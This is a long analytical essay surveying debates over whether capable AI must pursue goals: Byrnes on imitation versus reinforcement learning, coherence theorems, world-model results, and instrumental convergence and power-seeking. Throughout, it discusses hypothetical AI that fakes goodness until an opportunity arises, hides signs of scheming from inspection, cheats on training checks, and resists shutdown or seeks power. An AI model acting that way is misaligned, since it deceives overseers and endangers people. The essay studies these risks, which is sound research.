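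A consequentialist also learns from people without becoming like them. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer who lacks social instincts learns that people who queue here get ice cream, and will join the queue if he already wants some, but he gains no new wish to do what Ahmed does. Most people, by contrast, have an innate drive to fit in, and Byrnes thinks this leads them to expect the same of any intelligent machine.

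Several readers asked how Byrnes knew that there were only two explanations. He granted that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but doubted that it would lead to superintelligence. If another approach looked likely to do so, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That argument is weak because Scientist AI, which is meant neither to imitate people nor to pursue outcomes, is a candidate for a third approach. But it is a better candidate for explaining a disease than for running a company, and Byrnes's examples mostly involve acting over long periods.

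He concludes that either language models will keep relying mainly on imitation and never become superintelligent, or someone will change them so that they can go far beyond human data, which would mean giving them the full power of consequentialism. In the first case, he thinks some other kind of AI will eventually become superintelligent. He expects this outcome, but thinks the danger is much the same either way.

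### Counting bits in a hard proof

Byrnes supports his account of current models with an example whose numbers he calls a guess. An untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof when asked for a difficult one in mathematics. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, RL from human feedback to 1%, and RL from verifiable rewards to 30%.

Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, as on Yudkowsky's scale. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 bits. The next stage multiplies it by 10 and the last by 30.

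| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| RL from human feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RL from verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Byrnes concludes that the later stages mostly select among patterns of behaviour that pretraining has already produced, and adds that they change the weights much less than pretraining does. In RL from human feedback, developers often penalise the model for moving its outputs too far from the pretrained ones. RL from verifiable rewards uses more computing power, but he thinks most of that goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. He also cites experiments that suggest a limited role for this kind of RL.

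The percentages depend heavily on the starting point. If a proof is 100 fragments long and the model chooses each fragment at random from 100,000 possibilities, the chance of producing that exact proof is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. Measured from that starting point, pretraining's share would be 99.5%, even though the later stages would contribute as many bits as before. Most of the extra bits go into writing recognisable mathematics, which an honest mathematician and a cheat both have to do.

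The count therefore can't show which stage shapes a model's motives, because a few bits can determine what a model is trying to do even if nearly all of its knowledge came from elsewhere. Suppose a pretrained model tackles problems like a conscientious mathematician 97% of the time, and like someone who will do anything to pass the check the other 3%. The two later stages in Byrnes's example together supply about 8 bits, enough to multiply the odds of the second pattern by about 300. If all of that selection favoured the second pattern, its share would rise from 3% to about 90%.

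### How training changes the mix of behaviour

Byrnes's own account of motives, which does not rely on the bit count, divides a model's behaviour into three kinds. Some is good and stays good when circumstances change. Some looks good but would turn into betrayal if the model got the opportunity. The rest is plainly unhelpful, such as incoherent or bad-tempered replies. He drew the proportions as pie charts without figures, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument.

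| After this stage | Good and stays good | Good until an opportunity arises | Plainly unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| RL from human feedback | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| RL from verifiable rewards | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Pretraining gives a favourable start because, in the text people write, kindness is seldom the first step of a plot. RL from human feedback then removes most of the unhelpful behaviour. But the people who score the replies can't distinguish real goodness from temporary goodness, so both grow, and the ratio of real to temporary stays at 9 to 1. RL from verifiable rewards selects for success by whatever means work. Byrnes thinks this favours treachery, and in the invented figures the ratio falls to 2 to 1. Users would see the model improve at every stage, because the only behaviour they can recognise as bad falls from 50% to 4%.

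Byrnes calls this trade-off an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but get a worse ratio of treacherous to trustworthy behaviour. Better training can make the ratio worsen less. For example, some early training tasks had faults that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can repair these. Byrnes doesn't know whether better training can prevent the worsening entirely. He points out that a model could probably do better at any task if a secret copy of it were gathering resources elsewhere, so a method that rewards only success always encourages such plans to some extent.

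Nobody has measured the hidden slice of the pie. Byrnes relies partly on his general argument about ruthlessness and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Those reports are evidence that training models to reason has some downside, but they aren't evidence of the patient, undetected treachery that worries him most, because the users caught the models cheating.

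Byrnes thinks the kind of AI he expects to come next would have no favourable start. A "brain-like" AI in his sense learns by reinforcement throughout. One part predicts what will happen, another proposes actions, and a third, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Its desires come from a reward function that programmers write, much as hunger and pain shape what people want. Byrnes expects the source code to contain an empty space marked "reward function", and says nobody knows of anything to put there that wouldn't lead the AI to try to kill everyone.

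### The sealed box

Humans have much the same brains as their ancestors in Africa tens of thousands of years ago. Those ancestors had no textbooks, and they and their descendants invented language, farming, mathematics and industry themselves. Byrnes uses this to set a standard for superintelligence. To meet it, millions of language models left in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years would have to make as much progress as human civilisation did over a similar period.

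Byrnes thinks that current language models could not keep building on their own discoveries. They could keep their discoveries as notes in the text they read before answering, but he thinks they handle large bodies of unfamiliar, interconnected ideas badly if none of those ideas are in their weights. The alternative is to keep updating the weights, but then something has to decide which new ideas are worth learning. If the models learn every idea they rate as correct, errors build up. Suppose 99% of the ideas accepted in each round are sound, and every idea builds on one from the round before. After 100 rounds, only about 37% of the chains of ideas would be free of error.

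Some test therefore has to filter out the bad ideas, and Byrnes argues that any test that can do this for centuries must depend on consequences, such as whether a machine works or a plan succeeds. Over the centuries, the models learn more from that test and human text accounts for less of what they know, until, he thinks, almost everything about them comes from the test, including their aims. He suspects that anyone who worked out such a box in detail would find that ruthless agents either have to be put into it or will develop inside it.

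The argument that something must check new ideas is convincing. But the objection to Ruthenis's argument applies here too, because a system can have an objective in its reasoning without pursuing outcomes in the world. Byrnes includes plans and strategies among the things the models must select, which makes his case stronger for a civilisation than for a mathematics department. A box that only had to produce new mathematics might work with a much safer test.

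### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Some of the people building the kind of AI Byrnes warns about agree with him that imitation is not enough. Two of them are David Silver, who led work on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), they argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that those data don't contain new theorems and technologies anyway. They argue that experience does not run out in the same way, because a better agent generates better experience to learn from.

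Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, making attempts that a proof system checked.

They want to extend this approach from mathematics to the world in general, with four changes:

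- An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, where most chatbots start afresh with each conversation. It could accept a loss now for a larger gain later.
- It would act through computers, instruments and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Its rewards would come from what happens after it acts. A person who judges a cake recipe by reading it may undervalue a good one, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes.
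- It would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, and might learn to reason in ways unlike human language.

Silver and Sutton also think that imitation can trap a system in the errors of its time. An AI trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past both ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect AI will have to do the same.

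They address the danger of chasing a single number by letting user feedback adjust the reward. If a user asked an agent to improve their fitness, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the combination would change if the user was unhappy with the results. User satisfaction would be the upper-level objective and the measured signals the lower-level one, so a little human data could guide a great deal of learning.

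Byrnes argues in a separate post that this doesn't solve the problem. The feedback can correct a poor choice of signals, such as one that rewards steps so heavily that the user gets injured. But an agent that plans years ahead can also predict the feedback. It might earn reward by making the user healthier or by making the user report satisfaction, and a reward calculated from reports can't distinguish between the two. Silver and Sutton's method is likely to work best while users can still tell when something has gone wrong.

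Silver has since left DeepMind to build such a system. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was registered in November 2025 and aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. By late April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reported an agreement for computing power in June. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that the company had hired senior researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is stronger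 evidence of Silver's reputation than of the method.

Sutton is pursuing a similar aim with the researcher Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their target as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton says in the interview that the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because all learning is continual.

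### LeCun's planner

In 2022, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He also wants AI to plan with a world model, but relies much less on trial and error. His system would learn how the world works mainly by observing it, then choose actions by working out which best satisfy its objectives.

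The objectives are costs that the system tries to keep low. Some are fixed and can't be changed by learning. A trainable critic estimates costs further in the future. The system acts by direct optimisation: it proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the results, adds up the costs and adjusts the sequence to minimise the total. LeCun also includes a faster mode in which the system acts immediately. It can learn these quick reactions from its own earlier planning, which makes them amortised.

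Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor that needs 2 minutes but has a 10% chance of hitting someone, or a longer route that needs 5 minutes and is safe. If its designers count a collision as 100 lost minutes, the corridor's expected total is 2 + 10 = 12 minutes and the longer route's is 5, so the robot takes the longer route. If they forget to include collisions, it takes the corridor.

The example shows the design's appeal and its danger. Engineers can write a safety rule into the costs, and the robot will take account of it in every plan, whereas a language model may follow an instruction one day and ignore it the next. But the robot gives no weight to anything the engineers leave out, and fixing the costs preserves any mistakes in them as well as preventing drift. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design, like Silver and Sutton's, has an unsolved alignment problem.

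LeCun's group at Meta built part of the design before he left. The group's V-JEPA 2 model learned from video to predict what would happen next, and researchers used a version of it to plan simple robot tasks such as picking up objects. LeCun then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds AI around world models. These robot tasks are far simpler than autonomous science, so neither his hopes nor Byrnes's fears have been seriously tested.

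### Would decent goals survive?

Readers of Byrnes's 2026 post suggested a more hopeful sequence, in which a model first learns human-like values from text and reinforcement learning then makes it a better planner without removing those values. One reader thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce AI like a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals and avoids doing anything very dangerous. People learn this way. They choose projects that fit their values, get better at carrying them out, and often notice when success at a project starts to conflict with what they care about.

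Byrnes replied that people who expect this rarely say where the training data for years of further learning would come from. He thinks the values from pretraining will fade if the data come from a test of success. The reader suggested continuing to train the model's character throughout, which would stop character training from becoming a tiny share of the total. If a model goes through 99 further rounds of learning, each as large as the original training, the original makes up 1% of the total. But if developers reserve a tenth of every round for character, character training's share never falls below about 10%. Whether that is enough depends on what happens when good character and the test of success conflict, and on whether the training produces good values or only good behaviour when the model is observed.

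People are the best evidence for the hopeful view, because they plan well enough to build civilisations and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this. He believes that an AI could be a partial consequentialist that also has other kinds of preference, just as someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may put all their ingenuity into being one. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky. But he attributes human decency to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and no one yet knows how to write those instincts as code. He thinks a solution probably exists, and is looking for one.

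Another reader doubted that decency needs such a special mechanism. The reader argued that people are good at detecting false friends, so evolution favoured those who really cared about others, and that developers could apply similar pressure by watching AI systems closely and examining their internal workings. The reader added that keeping up a pretence for years is hard work. Byrnes answered that lying tires people emotionally, because most of them are not sociopaths, but takes little mental effort. For example, people switch easily between discussing the plot of a television series and discussing its actors. If developers trained a model against signs of scheming they found inside it, he would expect the model to learn to hide those signs.

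The same reader asked what would change Byrnes's mind. He gave three results that would confuse him to different degrees:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RL from verifiable rewards and got a model that was not ruthless.
- He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.
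- He might be confused if a decent model regularly produced results to which the pretrained model would have given a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, even with clever sampling.

Byrnes cautioned that being confused is weaker than changing one's mind. So even if developers used much more RL and their models still behaved well, this would not be much evidence against his view.

### Could a model learn how to learn?

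The view that AI must either imitate or optimise assumes that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge. But people learn and invent, so a good enough imitation of a person should presumably do so too. Byrnes distinguishes what a person knows from how they come to know it. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If it read the diaries of 1,000 such students, it would learn category theory and all the usual misunderstandings. Byrnes doesn't think it would learn how to get from ignorance to understanding in a subject that nobody had yet invented.

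*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which developers train a model on data that contain no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and related objects, and then give it several textbooks on the subject to read before it answers questions. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas in the subject build on each other, so understanding eigenvectors, for instance, requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense by the fourth. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the books again in the few dozen layers of each forward pass.

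One reader objected that the model could work out what a matrix is, write notes that suit it and use them in later passes, and that RL could train it to write such notes well. Byrnes replied that notes are just more textbook material. He compared the situation to a long line of capable adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for an hour, leaves notes for the next and then gets fired. Nobody would have time to become familiar enough with the ideas to add to them, however good the notes were.

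Byrnes is probably right that familiarity matters, but he may underrate the notes. The one-hour limit is for a person, and a model's equivalent limit depends on its size and on how well it has learned to take in unfamiliar explanations. Models can already use written reasoning to work through more steps than would fit into one pass. As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had tested the question by training a model without linear algebra. The same reader made the more practical point that AI might not need to invent whole fields to automate AI research, since so much easy work remains in existing mathematics and computer science.

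Developers have tried to get around the problem in both ways. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that researchers largely treated continual learning as a matter of managing the text a model has in front of it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory and note-taking will make this approach quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Others want to change the model's weights. Readers of Byrnes's post pointed to work by Sakana, a company that trained a network to turn a document into a small update to a language model almost instantly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

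If weight updates succeeded, that would not refute Byrnes's narrower claim, because the learning would come from a program that collects data and adjusts the model, not from the model imitating a learner. He would ask how the program decides which data to keep, as he does about the sealed box.

### The case that AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose dispute that powerful AI will be hard to control, and put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. They compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can only offer examples, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably kind, but engineers can read every weight in a network and calculate how to change each one to get the behaviour they want.

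Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes more of their arguments. They argue that engineers control everything a model perceives, and can test it in thousands of simulated situations, resetting its memory each time so that it can't adapt to the tests. And if a model were secretly planning murder, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuits it used could instead improve the model's performance.

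Byrnes answers that these arguments fit language models much better than brain-like AI. A person can lie in bed and work out something important about physics, so controlling what an AI perceives does not determine what it thinks. If an AI learns all the time, reading the morning paper changes its weights, and it is no longer exactly the system that was tested yesterday. People also keep secret desires for years without their brains erasing them. He suspects that the learning process that edits desires in such an AI would be much cruder than the one that trains language models.

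His replies weaken the case but don't remove the engineers' main advantage. Engineers could still read and change the weights of a brain-like AI. They could also let copies of it learn for a while in many different settings and test what each had become, which nobody can do with a child. The argument about secret plans is the least secure, because training removes what lowers the score, and a plan that waits for an opportunity may barely lower the score until the opportunity comes.

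Byrnes concedes that if future AI is trained much as language models were in 2023, he finds many of Pope and Belrose's claims plausible, along with many pessimistic ones. He would still expect trouble even if control were technically easy, because people would have to choose to use that control. He expects that some people will want an AI that is determined to make them rich or win a war, some will think it unethical to build minds that only serve, and a few will remove the controls to see what happens.

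## Whether broad competence requires goals

The four positions differ first on whether any broadly competent system must pursue goals. Ruthenis argued from how a general mind has to reason, whereas the better-known coherence argument is based only on a system's choices. According to that argument, an agent whose choices are inconsistent will waste resources, so a competent agent must choose as if it were maximising something.

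### The money pump

Suppose a company lets an AI decide where to keep its stock. The AI prefers the red warehouse to the green one, the green to the blue, and the blue to the red, and it will pay $100 for each move to a warehouse it prefers. If the stock starts in the red warehouse, the AI will pay to move it to the blue one, then to the green one, then back to the red one. The stock is now where it started, the company is $300 poorer, and the AI would pay to repeat the same moves, a problem philosophers call a money pump.

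An agent that ranks its options from best to worst, with no circles, is safe from this pump. Similar arguments cover choices under uncertainty. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, including the absence of circles. For any such agent, one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If the red warehouse has a utility of 1, the green 0.6 and the blue 0, the agent will choose the green one for certain over a coin toss between the other two, because the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5.

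On this argument, if people could spot a superintelligent AI agent wasting money in this way, the agent could too, and would presumably stop. It should therefore look to people like an expected utility maximiser. Many kinds of maximisers have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so the argument seems to show that competence alone leads to a dangerous kind of goal-directedness.

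### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Given a list of what an agent would do after every possible history, we can define a function that gives the agent 1 point whenever it does what is on the list and 0 points otherwise. The agent always does what is on the list, so it maximises this function.

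Even a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator can be described as maximising a utility function. Nobody can exploit the robot, since it isn't trying to keep anything, and if it breaks down, one can say that its utility function favoured breaking down at exactly that moment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that whatever an agent does, an observer can find its behaviour consistent with a utility function that ranks the resulting history above all others.

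Shah's function can do this because it scores whole histories, including the agent's actions. A function that scores only the state of the world at one moment is much more restrictive. Roko's alternating program, from the 2008 comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, shows the difference. He compared it with a program that outputs A once and stops, which does maximise a function over states, with A worth 1 and B worth 0.

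A function that scores only individual states can't explain a program that alternates between states A and B. If A is worth more than B, the program should stay in A, and if B is worth more, it should stay in B. If they are worth the same, every program does equally well, so there is no reason to expect alternation. A function that scores sequences can explain it. If each change of state earns a point, the sequence A, B, A, B, A earns 4 points, the most possible in five steps, while A, A, A, A, A earns none.

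Another reader asked who defended utility functions over states, since the standard frameworks define utility over whole histories. People care about pleasure, for instance, which a snapshot of the universe can't capture because pleasure takes time. This is a problem for the coherence argument, because utility functions over snapshots leave out much of what people care about, while utility functions over histories fit any behaviour, including random twitching.

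The money pump has the same weakness. It harms the AI only if the AI cares where the stock ends up and how much money is left. People who pay for a ride on a Ferris wheel also end up where they started with less money, and they don't feel cheated. An AI that liked moving stock around would likewise be buying something it wanted.

To get from coherence to goals about the world, the argument must also assume that the agent cares mainly about how the world turns out and not about which actions it takes on the way. Under that assumption, going round in circles is a waste, but the theorem does not supply the assumption. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but maintains that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Some defenders also read the coherence argument more modestly, as showing that an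 agent which already pursues goals should do so by maximising expected utility. Shah does not dispute this.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

Training is the most likely source of goals. One critic of Shah pointed out that reinforcement learning usually scores later results. A strategy that runs in circles gets a low score, so training will remove even a consistent preference for circular histories. Another participant replied that this argument is good but relies on a fact about how people train AI. The reply is right, so the argument doesn't cover systems trained differently, such as Scientist AI, whose designers avoid rewarding it for what happens in the world.

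A second source might be the limit on an AI's size. A table listing what to do after every possible history would be larger than the universe, so any real AI must follow a more compact rule, such as "bring about this outcome". But "twitch at random" is compact too, and so is the rule in another of Shah's examples, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Requiring compactness therefore excludes most of the strange functions, but the remaining ones need not be about outcomes.

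Katja Grace (2021) defends a weaker link in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent that notices it is wasting resources has a reason to change itself, so incoherence creates pressure towards coherence even if no theorem guarantees the result. Grace has also pointed out that these changes may not make the agent coherent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to like them equally, its preferences will still be circular. Experiments are needed to determine how strong the pressure is and how far it pushes a particular system.

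Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI systems, particularly if they rely on deep reinforcement learning. He denies only that the coherence theorems show this.

### What competence at many goals implies

The idea of a goal is more useful if it predicts what a system will do in new situations. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone. Describing a program as "trying to win" therefore predicts how the first will play under the new rules, but not the second.

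*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can cope with many different goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent is given a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and acts on it. A goal may offer alternatives and may have many steps, and the number of steps is its depth, n. The agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent by at most a fraction δ of the latter's rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

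The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions available, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. The agent's choices involve no randomness. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

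Under these assumptions, an observer can work out a world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives, that the door opens at most r times in ten pushes or that it opens more than r times, and the robot must commit to one. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative. "More than 2" has a 62% chance and "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 3. From this, the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. The observer can repeat this for every action and state.

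If P is the true probability of some result, the observer's estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With δ at 0.1, the error for the door is at most 22 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, 7 points at depth 101 and 2 points at depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough tasks must contain a fairly good model. At depth 1,001, its choices would reveal the door's behaviour to within 6.5 points.

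The result depends on the agent planning several steps ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which cares only about the next state can act optimally without its choices revealing any of these probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model.

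The theorem shows that an agent competent at achieving goals must have a world model. It does not show the converse, so it gives no reason to think that a system which understands the world must pursue goals. It also does not show that the agent uses its model to plan, because the information is in the agent's choices, and an enormous table of good responses to every goal would contain the same information.

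The theorem does suggest that goals would be easy to add. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective without further data. Anyone with the explainer's world model would need to add only an objective and a planner, as Hutter did to turn a predictor into AIXI.

### From goals to power

The next step in the argument for danger is that an agent with almost any goal will find power useful. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

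In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this idea into theorems. In a small example of how they work, an agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms, any of which the agent can settle in. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, going right is best for three-quarters of the possible reward functions, because the right door leads to more places where the agent can end up.

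Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for a wide class of environments. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises them as showing that the best policies for random reward functions tend to move towards states with high power, meaning the ability to reach valuable states later. Being shut down usually reduces that ability.

These theorems count reward functions, but engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner acknowledged this objection in an online discussion, but thought it mattered little because the theorems still describe the pressures on an optimiser. The theorems also concern agents that choose perfectly and already maximise a reward attached to states of the world, so they assume what the coherence argument failed to establish.

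An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumes instead that extra resources would let the agent get strictly more of what it values, so every optimal strategy uses them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in some region and can use up the resources there to get more of what it values elsewhere, it will do so, even if people live there. This conclusion follows easily, but only if the agent is completely indifferent to those people.

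### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish what the case for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

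Thorstad cites the philosopher Gallow, who also gives reason to treat the first two claims separately. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger still, since most people want a salary and few rob banks, but even fewer try to rule the world.

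The bank example does not contradict Turner's theorems, because a single reward function can include fairness and other people's welfare along with money. An agent with such a function may belong to the minority for which seizing power is a bad choice. Counting all possible reward functions can't settle the important question of whether training produces agents in that minority.

Defenders of the third claim often answer that AI will probably be misaligned. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that this desire outweighs its concern about disempowerment. He doubts that training will go so badly wrong, partly because language models understand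 human morality well. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

That answer is weak evidence because it shows that the model could say what a decent person would say, but not how it would act over a long task. Thorstad himself notes that a system with the goal of disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it.

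*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence. It defines three versions of the thesis, of different strengths, and argues that the thesis is more likely to predict what AI agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The bank example shows why. The proceeds of a robbery would advance only some of a person's goals, while control over nearly everything could advance nearly all of them, perhaps including fairness. But the paper doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe, because it treats the difficulty of removing unwanted tendencies from AI as unclear. Its position is therefore closer to Thorstad's than the two titles suggest.

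*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that power-seeking may be hard to train away, because gaining power often leads to useful results, which people reward. If they punish only the power-seeking they notice, they may teach a model to hide it. The paper also cites experiments in which language models trained to maximise the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. These results support Thorstad's second claim, at least in games, but are far from establishing the third.

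### Weaker kinds of goal-directedness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tries to state the worry without relying on utility maximisation. He asks only whether a system does "agentic planning", meaning that it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. His standard example is a person planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. The system's inner workings need only resemble this closely enough for the description to predict what the system does.

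A system can be goal-directed without representing its objective explicitly, planning all the time, or having goals that are simple, long-term or constant. AlphaZero counts as goal-directed, but thermostats and randomly twitching robots don't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective of its own.

To be dangerous in Carlsmith's sense, a planner also needs strategic awareness, which means that its model of the world covers what would happen if it gained power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. This requirement gives a more precise answer to Müller and Cannon's question about when a Go program would become dangerous.

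Carlsmith doesn't think that all competence requires agentic planning. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to, at least at the levels of performance he had seen, and an automated economy might rely mostly on specialised systems. But he gives reasons to expect agentic planners. He expects planning to be useful for many tasks, and thinks that building a planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that does them. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

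Grace distinguishes strict utility maximisers, which always do whatever scores highest on one function given their beliefs, from pseudo-agents, which only resemble them. No physical system can do the calculations that strict maximisation requires, so she classes all real goal-directed systems, including people, as pseudo-agents. Weak pseudo-agents make some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently.

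Her example is a thermostat. A slightly better one might also open the windows, and a much better one might buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An AI could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, making forecasts and strategic plans but ignoring most of the effective but outlandish ways to do it. Theorems about perfect maximisers have little bearing on such a system, because it may leave a useful source of power alone.

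Grace suggests that a huge collection of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without any tendency to become a more consistent agent. A reader objected that a robot following such rules would struggle if it found a person standing in the kitchen. This is a real limitation, because coping with new situations is part of general intelligence. Grace answers that users don't want the other extreme either, since a strict maximiser with slightly wrong goals would cause damage they would have to deal with. How much goal-directedness a system needs probably depends on how unpredictable its work is.

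### Which inferences hold

An agent that cares about outcomes and never wastes resources will act as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that can achieve many multi-step goals in a stable environment contains a model of that environment. And if an agent maximises a reward attached to states of the world, keeping its options open is the best choice for most possible rewards. All of these results assume an agent that already has goals or is good at achieving the ones it is given. They don't show that knowledge leads to goals, so a system that explains what it knows without having goals remains possible.

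Some kinds of competence require goal-directed behaviour by their nature. A system that runs a company for years, and recovers when its plans fail, is steering towards outcomes while it does so. It doesn't follow that the system will keep its goal once the job is over or seize power to achieve it. Both depend on what its training rewarded and on how consistently it acts on what it learned.

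## Whether current models owe their abilities to imitation or to reinforcement learning

The four positions also differ on which route current methods follow. If models get nearly all their skill from pretraining, Byrnes is right to call them imitators. If RL supplies much of it, developers have already started to rely on optimisation. Byrnes used a bit count to give pretraining 95% of the credit, but he guessed the numbers. Better evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after RLVR.

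### Why researchers count many attempts

One attempt per problem is a poor test of what a pretrained model can do. It may know a method that works and still try it only once in 50 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 2%, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is about 99.4%. If p is 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%.

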